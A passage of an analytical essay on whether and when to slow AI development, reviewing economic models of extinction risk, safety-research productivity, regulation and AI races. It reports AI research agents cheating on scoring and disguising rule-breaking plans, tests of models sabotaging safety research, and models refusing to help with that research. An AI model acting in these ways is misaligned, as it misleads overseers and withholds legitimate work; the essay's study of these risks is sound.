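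The post originally concluded that, if the planner can choose the length of the pause, pausing is worthwhile only when safety progresses rapidly and either the planner is patient or returns to consumption diminish slowly. A correction in August 2025 undermined this conclusion. The code had found the best option among similar pauses instead of the best overall, and a corrected version found more cases in which pausing is worthwhile. The post still shows the original table, which is therefore unreliable.

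Jones's all-or-nothing model gives a stronger case for waiting. When γ is 2, a one-off risk of 4 percent is just worth accepting for 10 percent growth. Because the gains barely justify that risk, delaying them by a year reduces total well-being by only about 0.1 percent. The delay is therefore worthwhile if safety work lowers the risk from 4 percent to 3.88 percent. With logarithmic utility, the lost growth matters more, and a year's work would have to lower the risk to about 3.3 percent.

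### Learning before committing

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the size of the risk. In reality nobody does, and waiting may be useful because people learn something in the meantime.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some of the industries using it can't switch back, and they go on doing damage in proportion to the technology's power. A planner therefore introduces it gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm. In the main example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 percent. It falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40.

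When potential damage is large, a planner should take longer to fully adopt a more powerful technology. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology makes output grow by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it makes output grow by 3.8 percent. A short delay loses only a small part of the benefits, but the damage from a mistake is permanent, and faster growth makes permanent damage much worse. With a 4 percent discount rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at the same rate as output has a total present value of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about $71, in the slower case and $500 in the faster case.

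If the damage is smaller than the benefits, the result reverses and faster growth calls for faster adoption. Even with large damage, faster growth can call for earlier adoption in the first industries. By the model's formula, they should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one overtakes existing technology sooner. The model also can't handle Jones's 10 percent growth, because totals become infinite once growth exceeds the discount rate. Its planner considers only expected output, so the model doesn't use γ.

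Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

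If full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI does damage of 3, and the planner values the second period at 0.9 times the first, the best first-period adoption is as follows.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | Full | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 40% | None | Full | None |
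| 50% | None | None | None |

These figures come from maximising Gans's payoff formulas directly, because some of the solutions printed in his 2024 draft don't follow from them. If people can withdraw a system that proves harmful, it can be worth trying one they expect to do more harm than good, because they will keep it only if it turns out well. If they can't withdraw it, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and can lead a mild pessimist to try it a little. When the learning happens in the lab, people never have a reason to hurry, and they have a reason to wait if they can't withdraw the system once it is in use.

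The distinction between reversible and irreversible releases helps show where the dispute over iterative deployment lies. Releasing a flattering chatbot is reversible if its developer can replace it within days. Releasing a model's weights for anyone to download is irreversible, and so is deploying any system that could cause a catastrophe before people react. Gans doesn't model that kind of catastrophe, since his planner always survives to use what it has learned.

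#### A speed limit that changes

Companies usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and they don't bear all the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show why a clean record can be dangerous under these conditions. When harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes a company a little more confident, and it may become confident enough to continue while the risk is still too high for everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo warn that "a little learning is dangerous" in reply to Sam Altman's argument that gradual release teaches developers to make AI safe.

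Koh and Sanguanmoo's remedy is a limit on how far a company may develop or deploy the technology, which the regulator loosens or tightens as it learns. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), where people learn both from use and from the passage of time, this limit becomes a cap on how much the technology can scale up in each period. The cap stops a company from going faster, but a company below it pays nothing. If a company slows down because of bad news that only it knows, society benefits, because a more cautious public would have wanted the same.

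Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company might learn or how much risk it would accept. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only such rule that the regulator would never want to abandon later. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer.

The proof supports a cap on speed but doesn't establish what the cap should be. To set it, a regulator must work out how fast it would go itself, given what it knows about benefits and harms, and people disagree about both. The model also has only one company. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft, turns Jones's model into a race between two teams. In one example, the leader runs AI for 139 years to keep its rival from overtaking it, when the best time for society is 40 years.

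### Putting the miss rate into the risk

None of these models includes the miss rate of pre-release testing as something that haste can change. Gans comes closest, because lab learning has a fixed chance of detecting harm, which corresponds to 1 − m. Jones simply chooses a value for δ. But if the danger comes from misaligned systems that pass testing, the earlier arithmetic can supply one:

δ ≈ N × q × m × c,

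where N × q × m is the number of undetected systems that developers release each year, 0.4 in the original example, and c is the chance that any one of them causes extinction. An invented value of 2.5 percent for c then reproduces Jones's yearly risk of 1 percent.

The next table assumes that growth is proportional to the number of systems, that γ is 2, and that longer testing would eventually find every fault.

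| | δ | g | g/δ | Best running time | Rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 10% | 10 | 4.5 years | 57% |
| Twice as many systems, same miss rate | 2% | 20% | 10 | 2.3 years | 57% |
| Twice as many systems, half the testing time each | 4.5% | 20% | 4.5 | None | None |
| Same number of systems, twice the testing time each | 0.2% | 10% | 50 | 20 years | 630% |

If the miss rate stays the same, doubling the pace gives society the same gain sooner, for the same total risk of about 4 percent. If the faster pace halves the testing time, the danger grows more than the benefits, and the planner should not run the AI at all. Doubling the testing time allows a far larger gain, again for a total risk of about 4 percent. But if 15 percent of misaligned systems are undetectable, the longer tests raise g/δ only to 13, and consumption merely doubles.

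But growth may not be proportional to the number of new systems. If 70 percent of it came from the spread of existing models, halving the number of new ones would lower growth from 10 percent to 8.5 while halving δ, and g/δ would rise from 10 to 17. This calculation assumes that all the danger comes from new releases. Undetected systems already in use may remain dangerous for years, and releasing fewer new ones would not reduce that danger. If they were the main source of risk, developers would do more good by finding and withdrawing them than by slowing the next release.

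## Whether extra time produces safety

Delaying AI is justified only if it makes AI safer. Bostrom and Jones had to assume the rate at which safety work does this, because nobody has measured it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models what a regulator can promise without knowing this rate.

### How the model works

In this model, a single AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, which builds stronger AI systems, and safety research. The modeled period starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. At full speed, customers get 45 percent of the computing power, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent. Total computing power doubles every six months and better AI systems speed up the research, so the company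 reaches the end point in 18 months and makes half of the progress in the last three.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that lowers the hazard of every later model. At any moment the hazard rate is

(state risk + step risk) × e^(−S),

so adding 0.69 to S halves it. Slowing down adds state risk, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but it also gives S longer to grow before the company reaches each dangerous level. Whether the delay helps depends on how fast S grows.

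S grows faster when the company uses more computing power for safety, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning happens anyway, for instance because the company studies the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety. If the company used all its computing power for safety, 20 times the usual share, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

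### Where the numbers come from

Most of the important inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes a hypothetical panel of risk assessors who put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if companies cover the 18 months at full speed. With legal limits on risk, the chance falls to about 40 percent while America stays ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment, and offers these figures only "for the sake of example".

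Gan uses the 40 percent figure to calculate how productive safety research would be, supposing that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction. During the pause, the company does its usual amount of safety work and its computing power doesn't grow. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent means lowering the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. Waiting adds about 0.018, so the year's research has to cut the original hazard to 0.493, or 36 percent of what it was. This requires each month of ordinary safety work to cut all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

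The model therefore can't prove that a pause works, because Gan chose the productivity that makes it work. The AI Futures Project didn't attribute the fall to 40 percent to a pause, either. But we can put other productivities into the same formula and start from a lower risk, since many people consider 75 percent far too high. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent.

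| Later hazard removed by a month of safety work | Risk after the pause, if 75% at full speed | If 25% at full speed | If 5% at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (Gan's figure) | 40% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 4.2% | 57% | 16% | 3.1% |
| 2.1% | 67% | 20% | 4.0% |
| 0.9% | 72% | 23% | 4.6% |
| None | 76% | 25% | 5.1% |

A pause that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 35 percentage points on a pessimist's estimate lowers it by only about three for someone who starts at 5 percent. Three points would still justify a year's delay by the earlier calculation, which required one or two if the delay postponed cures for most causes of death. To gain one or two points from a starting risk of 5 percent, safety work would have to remove about 2 to 4.5 percent of later hazard a month. People who think catastrophe is unlikely can therefore still favour a pause, but only if they believe safety research is fairly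 productive.

Gan's figure is optimistic compared with other models. Removing 8.3 percent of the hazard a month amounts to removing 64 percent a year. Research in Bostrom's late pause reaches a similar rate, 70 percent a year, but for less than four months, whereas Gan's company sustains its rate throughout. If research removed only a tenth of the hazard each year, the result would be close to the 0.9 percent row, where a year's pause does little good.

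### Learning first, then resuming

Gan's regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, which is about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped.

The company can keep both promises only if it learns enough about safety. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. At Gan's productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take 17.2. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If a month of ordinary safety work removes less than about 4.8 percent of later hazard, the company could not keep both promises even by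 spending all 30 months on safety research alone.

In one schedule that comes close to this limit, the company stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. Then it repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed, exactly one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that used to take half of the total needs only an eighth, and safety research gets the rest.

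This schedule works if each month of safety research removes at least 5.8 percent of later hazard. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services because computing power grows so fast that most of the value comes near the end. The 13 percent figure therefore understates the hardship. Few companies could survive 30 months without customers, and Gan doesn't model their finances.

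If the regulator can be sure that research removes at least 8.3 percent a month, the guarantee requires a much smaller loss of services. The company learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its computing power to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, but still lose about half over the first two.

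#### Safety work without a delay

A company can also do more safety research without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that takes the computing power for this research from its customers and still reaches every level of capability on time. Customers give up about two months' worth of average service over the 18 months. If the company spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety's share rises from 5 percent to almost 15 percent, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 58 percent. If it does most of the work early, the risk falls to 51 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, doing most of the work early lowers it to 14 percent.

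Safety work is better done early because it reduces more of the future hazard. Customers also lose less, since the company has less computing power at first and its models are weaker. In the best schedule Gan found, more than a third of the computing power goes to safety at the start, and the share falls back to 5 percent after about 15 months.

At Gan's productivity, the policies compare as follows.

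| Policy | Delay | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| Extra safety work at customers' expense, mostly early | None | 0.4% | 51% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then resume | 7.5 months | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then resume with all spare computing power in safety | 12 months | 13% | 2% |

The improvement that requires the least sacrifice is to move computing power from customers to safety research. This causes no delay, so it should appeal to people who oppose slowing down. There seems to be room for it, since Gan reports that in one week of 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6 percent of its research computing power to safety. But the gains are limited. If customers gave up six times as much, the risk would still be 30 percent, and slowing capability research as well would bring it down to 21 percent.

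The benefit of extra time also depends on how it is used. In one of Gan's comparisons, a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 20 percent if the company moves the freed computing power into safety research, but only to about 63 percent if it uses everything to serve customers. The AI Futures Project suggests the second kind of pause as a stopgap because it is easy to enforce.

All these results depend on the doubtful assumption that research can reduce every part of the hazard without limit. If just 2 percent of the final model's hazard of 57 came from faults that safety research couldn't reduce, those faults alone would contribute 1.14, and no delay would bring the total under the ceiling of 1.

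### Whether to slow down early or late

The companies' lead over their rivals limits how long they can wait, so they have to choose when to use the time. In the simplest version of Gan's model, a short pause saves this much hazard per month:

m × A − w.

Here m is the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of staying with the current model. At the start, A is 1.386 and w is only about 0.002, so waiting a month lowers the total hazard by 0.117. As the company advances, less hazard lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous, so from about month 16 waiting does more harm than good.

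A year-long pause therefore works best at the beginning. If the company moves its computing power from capabilities to safety, then follows its original path, the risk falls from 75 percent to 15 percent.

Bostrom prefers a late pause because researchers learn more from a finished system. Gan accounts for this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and still finds an immediate pause best. Waiting is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for later models. Even then, postponing the pause by nine months lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27 percent. Bostrom's preference depends on safety research speeding up more than twentyfold once AGI exists.

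The AI Futures Project also thinks slowing down matters most late in the process, when mistakes are most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment. Three-quarters of the hazard in Gan's scenario does fall in the last three months. But the group wants companies to withdraw a misaligned model from use while they fix it, whereas Gan's company keeps using its current model during a pause. Withdrawing the model would lower w, the main reason a late pause is harmful in Gan's formula. Gan's main scenario also has the danger end when the company reaches its final model, and a late pause looks better if the danger continues after that.

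The "early" period in Gan's argument starts when software engineering is fully automated. Members of the AI Futures Project give median forecasts for this between 2027 and 2030, and they are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at about that point. Some of them think starting now would clearly help, while others consider it neutral or weakly good.

They also give practical reasons not to wait. The government may change its mind, or people may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones. Governments and companies get better at slowing down by practising. But an early slowdown may use up part of the American lead, unless better security stops China from copying American models in the meantime.

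These reasons, together with Gan's results, favour starting the pause around when software engineering is automated over saving all the pause time for the last few months. Today's models already give researchers plenty to study, and a pause while models are still fairly weak exposes people to little danger. Waiting would be better only if researchers could learn far more by pausing later, or if the strongest models could be made harmless during the pause.

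#### If research achieves nothing

Timing still matters even if safety research is useless, because a permanent cap on capability research then only adds state risk. In one of Gan's examples, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 80 percent.

Pausing for a year at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the company has a more dangerous model while it waits.

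But Gan assumes that step risk rises only in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast more than doubles the hazard, as in the convex case that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, rapid progress after a pause could increase the danger instead. Forethought's warning about dry tinder is an extreme version of this worry.

### What automated researchers can do

The best direct evidence that safety work can be fast comes from AI systems that do it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten measurable faults to reduce, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, tried each one for about half an hour and built on one another's results.

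The agents made progress on all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Their leading methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, the agents overtook the best human idea for each fault after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, and Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150.

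In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This is an encouraging sign that each generation of AI may help to align the next.

None of this measures how much the chance of catastrophe fell. Chen and colleagues measured faults for which good tests already existed, and they haven't checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Many dangerous faults may appear only when agents work for days, so experiments on them take much longer. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Extra calendar time would help this kind of research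 most, because a company can run many long experiments at once but can't learn from one before it ends.

The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some agents disguised plans that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

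#### When nobody notices the mistakes

Automated research could mislead people even if the agents are honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents could produce persuasive work with systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model.

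In Gan's terms, the company would overestimate S. If it believed it had halved the final model's hazard 5.8 times, but two of those halvings rested on mistaken research, the true state risk would be four times the ceiling. The company would resume development because its research seemed to have succeeded, so a pause that looked productive could be worse than one that obviously failed.

AI doesn't yet seem good at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals in 92 pairs and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would agree 50 percent of the time, and the paper estimates that another human expert would agree 77 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to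 chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals addressed different questions, so the weakness may depend partly on how people ask.

Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed on which ones they preferred only an estimated 53 percent of the time. The 77 percent figure comes from cases that Baig and colleagues selected after discussion, keeping only those with strong preferences and large differences in score. If experts disagree this much about which projects are promising, a regulator can't learn how productive safety research is just by asking them.

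Deliberate sabotage is a separate danger. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. The models tested are far weaker than today's, so this result is only mildly reassuring. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. Such refusals waste some of the time a slowdown is meant to provide.

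### How to measure productivity

Better measurement would help even before anyone agrees to slow down. In Gan's scenario, evidence that ruled out productivity below 8.3 percent a month, rather than just below 5.8 percent, would cut the guarantee's five-year cost to customers by about two-thirds.

Researchers could plant faults in models, as in AuditBench, then give randomly chosen teams different amounts of time and computing power to find and remove the faults. If teams with three months removed hardly more faults than teams with one month, extra time would help little with that kind of work. Researchers could then train the repaired models further to see whether the faults return.

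It is just as important to know how much knowledge carries over to stronger models. Researchers could test this by applying a method that works on one generation, unchanged, to the next. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a system to predict a new model's faults from those of earlier versions. Researchers could check its predictions against existing models.

Such experiments would measure progress on faults that people know how to create or recognise, so they could still overstate how much safer a new, more capable system is. Data from companies' real safety work would help to address this problem. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to try out a minimum share of computing power for safety, between about 5 and 20 percent, and to publish the resulting research. If some companies began earlier than others, outsiders could compare how quickly their models improved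 on tests that none of the companies had seen.

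## Whether one company or country can slow down alone

Even if extra time makes AI safer, a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival and leave the world in almost as much danger. *Racing to the Precipice*, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, is an early model of this problem. In the model, each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and every team is tempted to give up too much because finishing first is valuable. Newer models show when companies would race even for a prize they don't want, and when they could hold back together.

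### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

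A firm with more rivals can gain proportionally more by moving resources from safety to speed. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 10 percent faster, its chance rises from 50 percent to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 percent to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of about 9 percent.

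In the model, firms above a critical market size race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Suppose, for example, that AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. A catastrophe costs every firm 10, and a safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and losing is worth −0.6 × 10 = −6. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to build it would rather build it first.

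In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars on the technology they warn about. A rule that slowed every firm would let them avoid a race that none of them wants.

### When two firms can hold back together

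In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies could slow down without any government. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible), while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur at hazard rate λ.

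Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves along the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no danger. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard above the threshold, the two options are worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

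Pacing is worth more to both firms when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that racing adds, and the right side is the profit growth that pacing gives up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2 a year, the hazard has to exceed 10 percent a year for pacing to be worth more than racing. With a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 10 times current yearly profit if the hazard is 5 percent, and 5 times if it is 15 percent.

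These firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they would race even at a 9 percent yearly risk of one. Jones's planner, who counts everyone's lives, would not accept a yearly extinction risk above 1.7 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Companies could therefore agree completely with one another and still go much too fast for everyone else.

Pacing may also fail even when both firms would prefer it. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so if the two are level and only one slows down, that firm loses profit without making anyone safer. A leader that slows down reduces the danger, but only until its rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

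A leader gains by holding back against such a rival only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, because α measures what the leader loses by giving up its own progress. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, this second limit is 15 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
| 10% to 15% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
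| Above 15% | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

In the middle range, the firms can keep pacing if each will race forever once the other starts racing. They can also get stuck in a race that both dislike. A public promise might help in this range by changing what each firm expects the other to do. Below 10 percent, a promise would achieve nothing because each firm would do better by breaking it.

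Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 4 and 6 percent, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. But a leader has to let its rival catch up before the two can pace together. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader may prefer to keep racing, so companies that wait too long may lose the chance to cooperate.

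### Hidden progress and slow news

Those results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Real companies keep their newest AI models private, as Anthropic did with the three that appeared in its December charts. In another version of the model, capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival can respond.

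With the same numbers as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive.

| Yearly hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 8 months |
| 11% | 17 months |
| 12% | 39 months |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

When firms only slightly prefer pacing, a few months of secrecy are enough to ruin it. An embedded evaluator with employee-like access could shorten that period of secrecy by reporting on models before their release. This benefits the company that lets the evaluator in, because its rival has less reason to suspect it of cheating.

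At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a second model, in which the danger comes only from developing AI and a firm that stops can't start again.

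If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite level of capability. If detection takes long enough, neither firm may ever stop, because its rival would find out too late to stop in response, and disaster is certain if both continue. Faster monitoring guarantees that both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so development goes somewhat further than it would with immediate detection.

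Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster, whereas two rational firms almost always stop when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, and a modest improvement in monitoring can do harm, because a firm that expects to learn fairly soon whether its rival has stopped can wait to find out, so neither stops first. Stopping early becomes worthwhile again only if detection is much faster.

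### How much one company's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies the 18-month scenario from his work on safety research to three competing companies. He calculates how much future hazard a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. Companies that set a common pace would accept a month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard. A company competing alone demands 8.3 points, for these reasons:

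| Reason for hurrying | Reduction demanded for a month's delay |
|---|---|
| Future profits are worth less than present ones | 0.25 points |
| The company counts only its own third of the shared loss | 0.50 points |
| A head start improves its chance of winning the market | 7.5 points |

Competing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At a common pace, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Voluntary audits like those in September's White House Accord barely change the incentive to hurry.

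The contest for the market is the largest factor in the table partly because Gan assumes that the companies devote half of their computing power to capability research, then makes the contest strong enough to explain that choice. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common pace, down from 65 percent (both figures are averages over two ways of doing the calculation). The 69 months reflect only the companies' interests, because the model leaves out what their customers would lose by waiting.

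In Gan's model, if one of the three companies almost stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50 percent of their computing power to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57 percent. This reduction is about 27 percent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three companies. Most of the reduction doesn't depend on the rivals. The risk would still fall to about 61 percent if they changed nothing, because Gan assumes that each company creates a third of the danger.

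In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, one of two equally advanced firms does not reduce the danger at all by slowing down alone. The results differ because the catastrophe has a different cause. One careful company helps if every company's undetected misaligned systems add to the danger, but its caution helps very little if the danger comes mainly from the first superintelligence and somebody else will build it at about the same time anyway.

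The models also differ on how rivals respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to slow down should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint have this effect only if the prize for winning is large enough. With three companies, the prize has to be worth more than three times what each company would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

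Sharing research could remove the incentive to race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan's companies would choose the slow common pace on their own. Real companies publish late and withhold some findings. Publication would also help foreign developers, an effect this model doesn't include.

### People in a simulated race

There is little evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played technology companies competing in pairs. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and earned 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

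The winner could also lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The results didn't support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, so the following results are more tentative.

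Players tended to copy their rivals. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This would raise a 50 percent chance of switching to about 65 percent.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the rival hadn't, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players further ahead more likely to choose it again.

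Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it. People might be more careful if they could ruin everyone, or less careful if they expected their rivals to do so anyway.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently provided a small real-world test of whether one company can slow down alone. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier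 development to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay doesn't affect any model that customers already use, so most of the harm to Anthropic will come later, if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. Some of the work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since better security makes its models harder to steal.

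The direct effect on safety is probably small. At the productivity Gan assumes, six weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 11 percent of later hazard. If Anthropic were one of three equally dangerous companies and the other two carried on, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 74 percent. The reassigned staff could improve on that, but Anthropic would have to do much more to make a large difference alone.

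It is too soon to tell whether rivals will follow Anthropic's delay. Mowshowitz, writing two days after the disclosure, says OpenAI also wants to pace development, but wanting to slow down requires much less of a company than postponing a training run. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its own test results, so that decision wasn't a response to Anthropic. Competitors' training schedules are mostly private, so outsiders might not know for months whether a rival had matched the delay or exploited it.

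### How far ahead America is

Governments face a similar problem, and the rival Americans usually have in mind is China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at only 4 to 8 months, though it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped.

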